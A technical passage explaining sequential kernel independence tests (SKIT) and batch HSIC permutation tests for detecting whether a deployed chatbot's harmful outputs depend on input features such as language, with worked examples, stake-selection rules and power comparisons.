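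Shuffling also makes Pearson's test valid, so the choice of statistic then affects only power. One of Berrett and Samworth's simulations used 100 records in a five-by-eight table, with dependence confined to four common cells. Their sum-of-squares test rejected independence 89% of the time, compared with 28% for Pearson's test with shuffling. However, Pearson's statistic divides by the expected count, which gives more weight to departures from independence in rare cells, so it may suit an operator who worries about harm in many small language groups.

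Shuffling is slow for large logs because the test has to recompute the estimate for every shuffle, and each table has a million entries for 1,000 records and four trillion for two million. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) proposes a variant of HSIC that avoids shuffling, but it is still a batch test.

### Testing again as the log grows

Podkopaev and colleagues simulated repeated use of the HSIC permutation test. They drew X and Y independently from a standard normal distribution, so every rejection was a false alarm. They ran the test with 1,000 permutations at each of twelve sample sizes, from 50 to 600 in steps of 50. The false alarm rate stayed at its intended level when they drew a fresh sample for each size, but rose above that level when they kept adding to the same sample and counted a false alarm if any test so far had rejected independence.

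A Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the looks, restored the limit in their simulation. It works because the probability of at least one false alarm is no larger than the sum of the false-alarm probabilities at each look. Podkopaev and colleagues give the n-th look a threshold of α/(n(n + 1)). Since 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the thresholds for infinitely many looks add up to α. At α = 5%, the threshold is 2.5% at the first look, 0.83% at the second and 0.03% at the twelfth.

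The correction reduces the test's power only slightly when dependence is strong and looks are few. In the running example, the p-value of 0.028 after 1,000 requests just misses the first threshold. If the next 1,000 requests bring the same results, four of the six harmful outputs are in the minority language, and the p-value falls to about 0.001, well below the second threshold. Weak dependence takes longer to detect, and by then the threshold may be very low. At the hundredth look it is 0.000005. With a normally distributed statistic, the test needs more than five times as many records to have an even chance of rejecting at that threshold as a single test at 5% would need.

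A permutation test with M permutations also cannot produce a p-value below 1/(M + 1). With 1,000 permutations the minimum is 0.0010, but at α = 5% the corrected threshold for the seventh look is 0.0009. The corrected test therefore cannot reject from the seventh look onwards, however strong the dependence. Rejecting at the hundredth look would take about 200,000 permutations.

This limitation also affects a comparison between the corrected batch test and the betting test, which Podkopaev and colleagues call the sequential kernelized independence test, or SKIT. They simulated records with Y = βX + noise for several values of β, and applied the corrected test after every 10 or every 100 records. SKIT had more power than either version. But the corrected test used 2,500 permutations, so at α = 5% it could not reject from the eleventh look onwards. It could therefore reject only within the first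 100 records when applied every 10 records, and only within the first 1,000 when applied every 100. Some of SKIT's advantage may come from the batch test having too few permutations.

An operator who wants to keep the batch test can space out the looks, for example by testing each time the log doubles in size. Ten looks then cover 1,000 to 512,000 records, and the last threshold is still 0.045%. However, if dependence becomes detectable just after one look, the operator won't detect it until the log has doubled again.

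### What a fixed sample size buys

If the sample size is fixed, the batch test is better. Podkopaev and colleagues ran both tests on the same 500 records from the model Y = βX + noise, and batch HSIC had more power than SKIT. Batch HSIC compares all 500 records with each other, while SKIT has to use the early records to estimate the witness function it bets with, which distinguishes real pairs from pairs with swapped Y values. SKIT's threshold also allows for any number of looks, which is unnecessary when only the final result matters.

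They also shuffled the 500 records many times, ran SKIT on each order and averaged the final wealths. The average is a valid e-value if the records are i.i.d. Averaging increased SKIT's power for moderate dependence and slightly reduced it for very weak or very strong dependence. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) increased SKIT's power with a better rule for choosing the stake.

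Simpler testing problems give an idea of how much power a sequential test can lose. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, test whether the mean is zero using 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The fixed-sample test has a power of 91%. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has a power of 79% if the gambler knows the true mean, and 47% if the gambler must estimate it along the way. For a smaller effect and 500 observations, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a power of 90% for the fixed-sample test and 44% for the anytime-valid test. They write that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice as many observations to match the fixed-sample test.

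The batch test has an advantage only if the analyst chose the right sample size beforehand. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a batch test planned for 2,676 observations has 95% power, while a sequential test has 73% at that sample size. The sequential test can continue past 2,676 observations, but on average it stops before then. The saving is especially large when the true effect is bigger than the one used for planning. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also notes that an anytime-valid test has power at every moment, not only at one chosen in advance.

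Koning and van Meer show that an operator with a fixed final sample size can look early without losing any power at the end. Their idea resembles the ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if a batch test at 5% rejects. As the data arrive, the ticket's fair price is 20 times the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the data so far, that the final test will reject. This price is a test martingale. If the final test uses a level of 4.75% instead, the ticket pays about 21, and its price reaches 20 once that probability reaches 95%. The operator can then stop and reject with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

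Holmes and Walker use this kind of rule but set the threshold by simulation, which makes the test slightly more powerful. With a maximum of 510 observations, their test had 91% power, compared with 90% for the batch test with 500. In a similar simulation, their test stopped after 384 observations on average.

These methods are harder to apply to dependence between inputs and harm scores because the probability that the final test will reject depends on the distributions of X and Y, which the operator does not know. Koning and van Meer's general solution is to take the smallest value of this probability over all distributions the null hypothesis allows, which can be difficult to compute. The operator also has to specify a final sample size, but a deployed system is usually monitored without one.

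### Choosing between the two tests

Podkopaev and colleagues recommend batch HSIC when the data set is fixed, no more data can be collected, and there is enough computing power. An auditor with a closed archive of 2,000 conversations is in this position. If the batch test fails to reject, the auditor can do little more, but SKIT would probably have had less power on the same archive.

SKIT is the better choice when records keep arriving. All the tests had low power at β = 0.1 in the 500-record comparison, but SKIT detected the same dependence in every run of a separate simulation that allowed up to 20,000 records. It can also save computation when dependence is strong. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of a dataset of two million records, which is too large for a permutation test, where SKIT might reject independence within the first 200.

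An operator with both an archive and live traffic can use both tests by dividing α between them. The batch test runs on the archive at level 2.5%. SKIT runs on the new records, starting with a wealth of 1 and raising the alarm when its wealth reaches 40 instead of 20. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%. The operator can also use the archive to choose the bandwidth and the first bets, because SKIT bets only on later records.

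## The sequential kernel independence test, step by step

The sequential kernelized independence test (SKIT) turns HSIC into a series of bets. In each round, the test takes two new records from the log and swaps their Y values. If inputs and harm scores are independent, the swapped records look just like real ones, and nobody can profit from betting on a difference. If they are dependent, a function learned from earlier records tends to score the real records higher than the swapped ones, and betting on that gap makes money. Podkopaev and colleagues built such tests from several measures of dependence, but proved the most about the HSIC version.

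### One round of betting

The gambler enters each round with some wealth, a history of earlier records, a witness function ĝ learned from that history, and a betting fraction λ between 0 and ½. The round has five steps:

1. Take the next two records, (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂).
2. Exchange their Y values, which gives the combinations (X₁, Y₂) and (X₂, Y₁).
3. Compute the payoff f = ½ × [ĝ(X₁, Y₁) + ĝ(X₂, Y₂) − ĝ(X₁, Y₂) − ĝ(X₂, Y₁)].
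4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λf. If it is now at least 1/α, reject independence and stop.
5. Otherwise, add the two records to the history, update ĝ and λ, and start the next round.

The gambler bets on each record once and learns from it only afterwards, so the gambler sets the payoff rule and the stake before seeing the records they apply to. The operator can check the result after every two interactions.

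The gambler cannot make a fair bet from a single record. Judging whether ĝ(X₁, Y₁) is high requires knowing the average score under independence, which depends on the unknown distributions of X and Y. The exchanged combinations provide a comparison, since X₁ and Y₂ come from different interactions and are therefore independent even if X and Y are dependent within each interaction.

The formula for the HSIC payoff in Podkopaev and colleagues' paper matches step 3 and is the right one to implement. Their general formula for payoffs of this kind has the wrong sign on its last term. With that sign, the four scores would not cancel under independence, so wealth could grow even without dependence.

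### What the witness function measures

For a history of n records, the witness function is

ĝ(x, y) = (1/c) × [average of k(Xᵢ, x) × l(Yᵢ, y) − average of k(Xᵢ, x) × average of l(Yᵢ, y)],

where the averages run over the n earlier records, and k and l are the kernels for inputs and harm scores. The first term measures how common records similar to (x, y) have been. The second measures how common they would have been if inputs and harm scores had been independent. The witness function is therefore positive for combinations that have occurred more often than independence predicts, and negative for those that have occurred less often.

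Suppose harmful outputs cluster among prompts about one drug. After a few such outputs, ĝ is positive for a harmful output to a prompt whose embedding is close to those of the earlier prompts, and negative for a harmless output to the same prompt. The gambler has in effect identified the topic, even though nobody defined it beforehand.

The number c is the square root of the HSIC estimate from the same n records. Dividing by it gives the witness a length of 1, whether the dependence is weak or strong. A weak dependence can therefore have the same witness as a strong one, but the gambler wins less often when the dependence is weak.

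The ideal witness, which Podkopaev and colleagues call the oracle witness, uses the true averages instead of averages over earlier records. Among all functions of length at most 1, it gives the largest difference in average score between real and exchanged combinations. The gambler doesn't know it, but ĝ approaches it as the history grows if the records are i.i.d. and X and Y are dependent.

### Why the bet is fair

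The proof that the bet is fair uses the feature lists behind the kernels. Let φ(x) be the feature list of an input x and ψ(y) the feature list of a harm score y. Then φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y) is the table of products of each entry in φ(x) with each entry in ψ(y). The witness ĝ is a table of the same shape, and ĝ(x, y) is the inner product ⟨ĝ, φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y)⟩, calculated by multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results.

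The payoff combines four such tables, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. They factorize just as ac + bd − ad − bc factorizes into (b − a)(d − c), which gives

f = ½ ⟨ĝ, (φ(X₂) − φ(X₁)) ⊗ (ψ(Y₂) − ψ(Y₁))⟩.

To find the average payoff, multiply out the brackets again. Each real combination has the average table μ_XY. Each exchanged combination has the average table μ_X ⊗ μ_Y, because its X and Y come from different records. There are two of each, and the factor ½ cancels the two, so the average payoff given the history is

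⟨ĝ, μ_XY − μ_X ⊗ μ_Y⟩.

The second table in this expression is the cross-covariance operator, whose squared length is HSIC. If X and Y are independent, all its entries are zero, so the average payoff is zero for any ĝ. A poorly learned witness can therefore cost the gambler money, but it can't push the false alarm rate above α. If X and Y are dependent and the gambler has the ideal witness, the average payoff is the operator's length, √HSIC.

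A payoff below −1 could leave the gambler in debt, so the proof also needs a bound. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and ĝ has length 1. For kernels that give identical values a similarity of 1, the squared length of φ(X₂) − φ(X₁) is 2 × (1 − k(X₁, X₂)), and likewise for the harm scores. Therefore

|f| ≤ √[(1 − k(X₁, X₂)) × (1 − l(Y₁, Y₂))] ≤ 1,

as long as similarities are never negative. The bound also shows which records can provide evidence. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.99, the payoff is at most 0.1 in size, even if one output was harmful and the other harmless. If the two harm scores are equal, the payoff is exactly zero, because exchanging them changes nothing.

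### The running example with the ideal witness

In the running example, with kernels that are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the ideal witness comes from the four differences between the actual probabilities and those under independence, which were all +0.00171 or −0.00171. Rescaling these differences to length 1 gives a witness of +½ for a harmful output in the minority language or a harmless output in another language, and −½ for the other two combinations.

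Suppose one of two new records is a harmful output in the minority language and the other is a harmless output in another language. Both real combinations score +½ and both exchanged combinations score −½, so the payoff is ½ × [½ + ½ − (−½) − (−½)] = +1. If the harmful output is in the other language and the harmless one is in the minority language, the payoff is −1. If the two records have the same language or the same harm label, the payoff is 0.

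| The two records | Payoff | Actual probability | Probability under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority harmful, other harmless | +1 | 0.00360 | 0.00052 |
| Minority harmless, other harmful | −1 | 0.00018 | 0.00052 |
| Same language or same harm label | 0 | 0.99623 | 0.99896 |

The probability of +1, for example, is 2 × 0.002 × 0.8991 = 0.0036, where the 2 accounts for the two possible orders. The average payoff is 0.00360 − 0.00018 = 0.00342, which equals √HSIC.

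The gambler is in effect betting at even odds on which language the harmful output is in. Under independence, if two records differ in both language and harm, the harmful output is equally likely to be in either language, even though one language is nine times as common as the other. The gambler therefore doesn't need to know the minority language's share of traffic. In the actual traffic, the harmful output is in the minority language in 95% of such rounds.

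If the gambler stakes half their wealth each round, a win multiplies their total wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. Starting from 1, they have about 17 after seven straight wins and about 26 after eight, which passes the threshold of 20. If they lose once along the way, they need ten wins instead of eight.

Wins are rare, so this takes time. The average log growth per round is

0.00360 × ln 1.5 − 0.00018 × ln 2 = 0.00134.

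Dividing ln 20 by this gives about 2,240 rounds, or 4,500 interactions. The true average is higher, about 2,440 rounds or 4,900 interactions, because wealth grows in jumps and usually overshoots 20.

A gambler who knows the minority language's 10% share can bet at 9 to 1 instead, and needs about 1,300 requests on average. The kernel test doesn't require anyone to specify the group or its share, but in this example it needs nearly four times as many requests, even with the ideal witness.

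### Choosing the stake

SKIT chooses the betting fraction λ with the online Newton step, which Podkopaev and colleagues take from work by Ashok Cutkosky and Francesco Orabona. The goal, as in Kelly betting, is to make log wealth grow as fast as possible. A round with payoff f adds ln(1 + λf) to log wealth, so the rule treats −ln(1 + λf) as a loss to minimize.

The slope of this loss, as λ changes, is −f/(1 + λf). If z stands for f/(1 + λf), the slope is −z, and the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves, is z². Newton's method looks for the minimum of a curve by moving downhill by the slope divided by the second derivative. The online version makes one such move per round, using the slope from the latest round and the total of the second derivatives so far:

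a_t = a_(t−1) + z_t²

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + 2.22 × z_t / a_t, with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above ½ lowered to ½.

The process starts with a₀ = 1 and λ₁ = 0. The constant 2.22 is 2/(2 − ln 3). A positive payoff makes z positive and raises the stake, while a negative payoff lowers it. As a grows, each payoff moves the stake less.

The table follows the rule through five rounds with nonzero payoffs. Rounds with a payoff of 0 change neither the stake nor the wealth.

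| Payoff | Stake | z | a after the round | Wealth after the round | Next stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.44 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 6.44 | 0.75 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 7.44 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| +1 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 8.04 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The first win earns nothing because the gambler has not staked anything yet. At half stake, a loss has three times the effect on z that a win does, so one early loss stops the betting until the next win.

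The signs in these formulas differ from those in the conference version by Podkopaev and colleagues, which has 1 − λf in the denominator of z and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Each round multiplies wealth by 1 + λf, so the printed rule, which would be right for a factor of 1 − λf, lowers the stake after a win and raises it after a loss. A test with these signs would still keep false alarms below α, since the stake depends only on past payoffs, but it could miss even strong dependence. In the running example, it would bet nothing until the first loss. A manuscript by Podkopaev and colleagues in the US National Science Foundation's public repository has the correct signs.

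The cap of ½ prevents ruin because the gambler can lose at most half of their wealth in any round. It also slows growth when wins are much more common than losses. In the running example, the stake under Kelly's rule would be 91% of the gambler's wealth.

For any sequence of payoffs between −1 and 1, betting with the online Newton step yields almost as much log wealth as betting the best fixed stake up to ½, chosen in hindsight. The shortfall grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the payoffs. Xu and colleagues argue that i.i.d. records don't require such caution, and that the rule gives too much weight to early payoffs, which the gambler earned with a worse witness.

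### Starting without a witness or a stake

The figure of 4,900 interactions is for a gambler who has the ideal witness from the start. A real gambler has to learn the witness, but this is unusually easy in the running example. With two language groups and a yes/no label, the four differences that make up the witness always have the same size. The estimated witness is therefore either the ideal one or its exact opposite, depending on the sign of the covariance between language and harm in the history.

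Before the first harmful output, the covariance is zero and the formula for the witness gives 0/0, so the gambler has to skip the round. In 69% of logs, the first harmful output is in the minority language, and the witness has the correct sign from then on. In the other logs, the witness starts with the wrong sign, and the first harmful output in the minority language usually produces a loss. This loss normally doesn't reduce the gambler's wealth, because the stake is still zero, and the new record then corrects the sign.

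A typical successful run therefore needs at least ten harmful outputs in the minority language. The first fixes the witness, the second raises the stake from zero to one half, and eight more take the wealth past 20. By a rough calculation that allows for losses, the alarm comes after about 6,000 interactions on average, when the system has produced about twelve harmful outputs in the minority language. If the operator instead waited to run a single test at 100,000 requests, the system would have produced about 200 by then.

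With embeddings, learning takes longer because the gambler has to find where in a high-dimensional space harmful outputs are unusually common. Podkopaev and colleagues tried SKIT on one such problem, using images of handwritten digits. Each record contained two images, and the kernels compared images without using digit labels. The test rejected independence in no more than the intended 5% of runs when the two digits were chosen independently. When both images showed the same digit in different handwriting, it detected the dependence within 1,000 records in nearly every run.

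### What the theorem guarantees

For i.i.d. records, Podkopaev and colleagues prove two results about SKIT with HSIC and the online Newton step:

- **If X and Y are independent,** the probability that the test ever rejects is at most α.
- **If X and Y are dependent,** wealth grows exponentially in the long run, so the test eventually rejects with probability 1.

The first result requires only that the kernels give similarities between 0 and 1. The payoff is at least −1 and has a mean of zero, and the gambler fixes the stake beforehand, so wealth is a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. The second result also requires kernels that can detect every form of dependence, such as Gaussian kernels. If the kernels can't detect the dependence that is present, the test is still valid but may never reject.

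The theorem also gives a minimum for the speed of growth. Let m be the average payoff with the ideal witness, which is √HSIC, and let s be the average squared payoff. For stakes up to ½, ln(1 + λf) is at least λf − λ²f², so a fixed stake λ makes log wealth grow by at least λm − λ²s per round on average. If m is smaller than s, the stake m/(2s) gives m²/(4s). Otherwise, a stake of ½ gives at least m/4. Since the estimated witness approaches the ideal one and the online Newton step nearly matches the best fixed stake, the long-run growth of log wealth per round is at least

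(m/4) × min(m/s, 1).

Because s can't exceed 1, the guaranteed growth is at least m²/4, or HSIC/4. This simpler bound can be extremely pessimistic because it allows for payoffs that are nearly always +1 or −1. In the running example, over 99% of payoffs are zero and s is only 0.0038. When payoffs vary so little that s is no larger than m, the guaranteed growth rises to √HSIC/4.

Podkopaev and colleagues also show that even a gambler who knows the ideal witness and the best stake up to ½ can't make log wealth grow faster than (m/2) × min(8m/(3s), 1) per round. This limit is at most about five times the guaranteed rate. It applies to bets with the HSIC witness, and log wealth may grow faster with other kinds of bet. The table applies these results to the running example.

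| | Log growth per round | Rounds to reach a wealth of 20 at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lower bound, HSIC/4 | 0.0000029 | 1,020,000 |
| Sharper lower bound | 0.00078 | 3,900 |
| Ideal witness with half staked | 0.00134 | 2,240 |
| Upper limit | 0.00171 | 1,750 |

An operator who planned with HSIC/4 would expect to wait for two million interactions, over 300 times the actual average of about 6,000. Even the sharper bound describes only long-run growth and leaves out the time it takes to learn the witness, so an operator with a short log can't use it to work out how likely the test is to detect the dependence.

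### Computing cost

To evaluate the witness on two new records, SKIT compares them with every record in the history. The computation per round therefore grows in proportion to the length of the log, and the total computation grows with the square of that length. After 6,000 interactions, the test has computed about 18 million similarities between inputs and another 18 million between harm scores. After a million interactions, it would have computed about a trillion similarities in total.

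Computing the witness's length c from scratch in each round would take more work, because c depends on all pairs of earlier records. Podkopaev and colleagues avoid this by keeping running totals. For each record, they store the sum of its similarities to all the others, and for the whole log, they store the sum of the products of input similarity and harm similarity. Updating these totals with new records takes no more work than evaluating the witness. This shortcut requires a fixed bandwidth, because a new bandwidth would change every similarity.

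A single batch HSIC estimate takes a similar amount of computation, but a permutation test has to repeat it for every shuffle each time the data are checked. SKIT needs no shuffles because its threshold of 1/α doesn't depend on the distributions of X and Y.

For a busy chatbot, even one pass over the earlier records may take too much computation. Since a bet can be fair without a good witness, the gambler can learn from a random sample of those records and keep the false alarm guarantee, although detection may take longer. Sampling is unnecessary with categorical data. In the running example, the witness depends only on four counts, and updating them takes the same small amount of computation in every round.

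The gambler can also bet on groups of more than two records. The payoff is then the average witness score of the real combinations minus the average score of all mismatched combinations in the group. The test stays valid, but the operator can check the result only after each complete group.

### Comparison with other sequential tests

An operator could also monitor for dependence by correcting a batch test for repeated looks, or by turning the problem into one for which a betting test already exists. Podkopaev and colleagues compared SKIT with one test of each kind in a simulation, and SKIT had more power than both.

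SKIT's advantage over the corrected batch test, which may partly come from too few permutations, does not hold in the running example. In the typical log, the corrected test rejects after 2,000 requests, when four of the six harmful outputs are in the minority language. By then, SKIT has used the first two of those four to learn the witness and the stake, so its wealth is at most 1.5² = 2.25. The corrected batch test is faster when the effect on a yes/no label is strong and the operator takes a few well-spaced looks. Because SKIT's threshold never rises, it is more attractive when the operator wants to look constantly or can't guess when the effect will become detectable.

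The other approach converts the problem into two-sample testing, the problem of determining whether two streams have the same distribution. One stream contains real records. The other contains artificial records that combine the X of one interaction with the Y of another, so they follow the distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. If the two distributions differ, X and Y are dependent. Podkopaev and colleagues applied an existing kernel betting test by Shubhanshu Shekhar and Aaditya Ramdas to these streams. They took the log three interactions at a time, using one as the real record and combining the other two into the artificial one.

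They attribute this method's lower power to inefficient use of data, since it needs three interactions for each comparison and SKIT needs two. In the running example, noise is a much bigger problem. The real record and the mixed ones come from different requests, so their witness scores often differ only because one request is in the minority language and another is not. Nearly all outputs are harmless, so differences due to harm are rare, and these chance differences in language obscure them.

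SKIT avoids this noise because its real and exchanged combinations contain the same two inputs and the same two harm scores, so anything that depends on language alone or harm alone cancels out. In the running example, the two-sample method would need about 200,000 interactions to reach a wealth of 20 with the ideal witness and the best stake, while SKIT would need about 4,500 with half its wealth staked.

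## What decides how quickly dependence is found

SKIT needs about 6,000 interactions to detect the dependence in the running example. Detection can take many times longer if harm is rarer, the numerical representation of the requests is poor, or the bet is badly chosen.

### Rare harm

Suppose both harm rates fall tenfold, to 0.2% in the minority language and 0.01% elsewhere. The minority language is still twenty times as risky as the others, but wins and losses are both ten times rarer. If the gambler stakes half the wealth, log wealth grows by 0.000134 per round instead of 0.00134. Even with the ideal witness, the gambler now needs about 22,000 rounds, each using one pair of records, to reach a wealth of 20.

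The slowdown is tenfold because the number of wins needed stays the same. A gambler who has to learn the witness and the stake still needs about twelve harmful outputs in the minority language, and it now takes about 60,000 interactions to see that many.

The average payoff m and the average squared payoff s both fall tenfold, so their ratio does not change, and the sharper growth bound, (m/4) × min(m/s, 1), correctly gives a tenfold slowdown. The simple bound, HSIC/4, overstates the slowdown as hundredfold because HSIC is the square of m.

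The table compares other changes to the example, using the ideal witness and a stake of one half, except in the last row, where the best stake is one third.

| Minority share of requests | Harm rate, minority / others | Wins per 10,000 rounds | Losses per 10,000 rounds | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% / 0.1% | 36 | 1.8 | 2,240 |
| 10% | 0.2% / 0.01% | 3.6 | 0.18 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 2% / 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.19 | 20,400 |
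| 10% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 98,000 |

A smaller group delays the alarm about as much as rarer harm does, and a smaller gap between the groups delays it more. In the last row, wins are as common as in the second row, but a third of the bets with a nonzero payoff are losses.

Harm rates this low are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 openly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it instead answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

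### Reviewing suspicious records more often

When harm is rare and people have to label the outputs, the operator will want the labelers to spend their time on suspicious records. Whether this is safe depends on how the operator selects the records.

Selecting records for review by input alone keeps the test valid. If X and Y are independent in the traffic, harm is equally common among all inputs, and it remains so when some inputs are over-represented. Suppose reviewers see every minority-language request and one in nine of the others, so that each group makes up half of the reviewed records. With the ideal witness, the gambler then needs about 1,600 reviewed records instead of 4,500. The operator reviews fewer records but waits longer, because it takes about 8,000 requests of ordinary traffic to collect the 800 minority-language requests needed. Selecting by harm score alone also keeps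 the test valid, for the same reason.

Selecting records for review by both input and harm score can create dependence that does not exist in the traffic. Suppose 0.29% of outputs are harmful in every language, and a filter passes every minority-language request, every harmful output and a random 10% of everything else. Among the reviewed records, the harm rate is still 0.29% in the minority language, but it is 2.8% in the other languages because the filter has removed most of their harmless outputs. SKIT would eventually reject independence, which is correct for the reviewed records but not for the traffic. Selection is guaranteed to preserve independence only if a record's chance of being selected is the product of two factors, one that depends only on its input and one that depends only on its harm score.

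An operator who knows each record's chance of selection can restore the original null hypothesis by weighting the payoffs. The gambler divides each payoff by the selection probabilities of both records, then rescales all payoffs so that none can fall below −1. With the filter above, the payoff is then +1 for a win and −0.1 for a loss, because the harmless output in a winning pair represents ten such outputs in the traffic. Very small selection probabilities slow the test, because one huge weight forces the gambler to shrink every other payoff.

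Angell and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to estimate harm rates. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

### Turning prompts into numbers

Kernels on text usually compare the prompts' embeddings, so SKIT can detect dependence between the embedding and the harm score, which may be weaker than that between the prompt and the harm score. For example, developers often train multilingual embedding models to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. With such a model, the operator in the running example would struggle to see any effect of language. The operator could fix this by adding the language as a separate input, but would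 first have to suspect that language matters.

The operator also has to choose the bandwidth γ in the kernel exp(−d²/γ²). Suppose the distance d is typically 0.6 between two prompts on the same topic and 1 between two unrelated prompts.

| Bandwidth | Similarity, same topic | Similarity, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

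At a bandwidth of 0.1, the test treats each prompt as similar only to itself, so earlier harmful outputs provide no information about new prompts. Payoffs are small at a bandwidth of 10 because the test treats all prompts as alike.

A common rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between records in an initial sample. In this example it gives about 1, because most pairs of prompts are unrelated. That avoids both extremes but may be too broad for harm confined to one narrow topic. At a bandwidth of 0.5, a same-topic prompt counts 13 times as much as an unrelated one, compared with about twice as much at 1. The gambler should not bet on the initial sample, because it helped to set the payoff rule.

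An operator who is unsure which bandwidth to use can split the starting wealth equally among several. With five bandwidths, the total wealth is always at least a fifth of what betting with only the best one would have produced. At the growth rate of the running example, making up that factor of five takes at most about 1,200 extra rounds.

### How the kernel test performed

Podkopaev and colleagues measured SKIT's power on simulated data whose difficulty they could adjust. They ran the test 200 times at each setting and stopped each run after at most 20,000 records.

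In the Gaussian model, Y = βX + noise, with β between 0 and 0.3. In the spherical model, X and Y are two coordinates of a random point on a sphere in d dimensions, with d from 3 to 15. These coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1. The dependence weakens as more coordinates share that total. The correlation between X² and Y² is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 in three dimensions and −0.07 in fifteen. SKIT stopped earlier when the dependence was stronger, and its power dropped at the smallest values of β and the largest values of d. A bandwidth from the median heuristic worked about as well as one calculated from the known distributions.

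On the pairs of handwritten digits, SKIT reached full power after about 500 records on average. An image has hundreds of pixels, so a kernel can work on data with many coordinates. But none of these experiments used text, and two images of the same digit are a strong and frequent signal, unlike a harmful output that occurs once in a thousand requests.

SKIT did worse when dependence oscillated rapidly. Podkopaev and colleagues drew X and Y between −π and π with a density proportional to 1 + sin(wx) sin(wy), which makes a checkerboard of crowded and sparse patches. A higher frequency w makes the patches smaller. At frequencies of 3 and above, SKIT missed the dependence in some runs even with 20,000 records.

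The bandwidth probably explains part of this. It was 3.6 in the notation used here, but a full wave at frequency 3 is only 2.1 wide, so the kernel averaged over both crowded and sparse patches. Xu and colleagues tested the same kind of dependence at frequency 5 and chose a bandwidth of about 0.25, one fourteenth as wide, by measuring power on separate data. An operator whose harmful prompts form many small clusters faces the same problem but has no separate data with known dependence for tuning the bandwidth.

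### Other kernel payoffs

The HSIC witness combines every pattern of dependence that the kernels can pick up. The constrained covariance, or COCO, uses only the strongest. It looks for one function g of the input and one function h of the harm score, each of length at most 1, with the largest possible covariance. The payoff is

½ × [g(X₂) − g(X₁)] × [h(Y₂) − h(Y₁)].

For a yes/no harm label, COCO and HSIC lead to the same bet, because a function can separate two labels in only one way. They can differ when the harm score has more than two values.

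Kernelized canonical correlation (KCC) maximises the correlation between g and h instead of their covariance, so it divides by their spread. This can favour a pattern that involves only a few records, because a function that is nearly constant on the other records has little spread. In a small sample, such a function may only be fitting noise, so KCC penalises functions with a large norm.

Both alternatives need more computation than HSIC. There is no formula for g and h, so the gambler has to solve an eigenvalue problem whose size grows with the number of logged records. Podkopaev and colleagues use approximations and update the functions only after 2, 8, 18, 32 records and so on. Their COCO implementation has the advantage of letting the bandwidth change during the test, which their fast HSIC updates do not allow. They prove that both alternatives limit false alarms, but prove eventual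 detection only for HSIC.

All these payoffs need kernels with bounded similarities, because otherwise a payoff could fall below −1. This excludes the linear kernel when a harm measure, such as money lost, has no upper limit. Podkopaev and colleagues solve this with a symmetry argument. Let W be the total witness score of the two real combinations minus that of the two exchanged ones, without rescaling. Exchanging the Y values turns W into −W. Under independence, the exchanged records are as likely as the real ones, so W is as likely to be +5 as −5. Any bounded function that changes sign with W therefore has a mean of zero and gives a fair bet.

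One such payoff is tanh(W/N), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1 and N measures the spread of earlier values of W. Another uses the rank of W's size. If the size ranks 98th out of 100 in ascending order, the payoff is 0.98 when W is positive and −0.98 when W is negative. A gambler can also train a model to predict the sign of W from its size, and bet only when the model predicts a positive sign. In simulations with the Gaussian model, the three approaches performed similarly.

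With linear kernels, this method becomes an anytime-valid test for correlation. It had high power in the Gaussian model but rejected no more than 5% of the time in the spherical model, where X and Y are dependent but uncorrelated.

### Betting with a classifier

A Gaussian kernel gives every coordinate of an embedding the same weight. If only a few of a thousand coordinates are related to harm, the rest dominate the distances between embeddings and hide the dependence, but a classifier can learn which coordinates matter.

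Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023), train a classifier to tell real combinations of input and harm score from exchanged ones. Its output g(x, y) runs from −1, for a combination that is surely exchanged, to +1, for one that is surely real. Each round has three steps:

1. Take two new records and exchange their Y values, as in SKIT.
2. Bet with the payoff ¼ × [g(X₁, Y₁) + g(X₂, Y₂) − g(X₁, Y₂) − g(X₂, Y₁)].
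3. Add the two real and two exchanged combinations to the training data, with their correct labels, and update the classifier.

This is equivalent to drawing one of the four combinations at random, having the classifier predict whether it is real or exchanged, and paying the gambler if the prediction is right, except that averaging over all four removes the randomness of the draw. Under independence, real and exchanged combinations have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on earlier rounds can predict better than chance. A badly trained or overfitted classifier only slows the detection of dependence.

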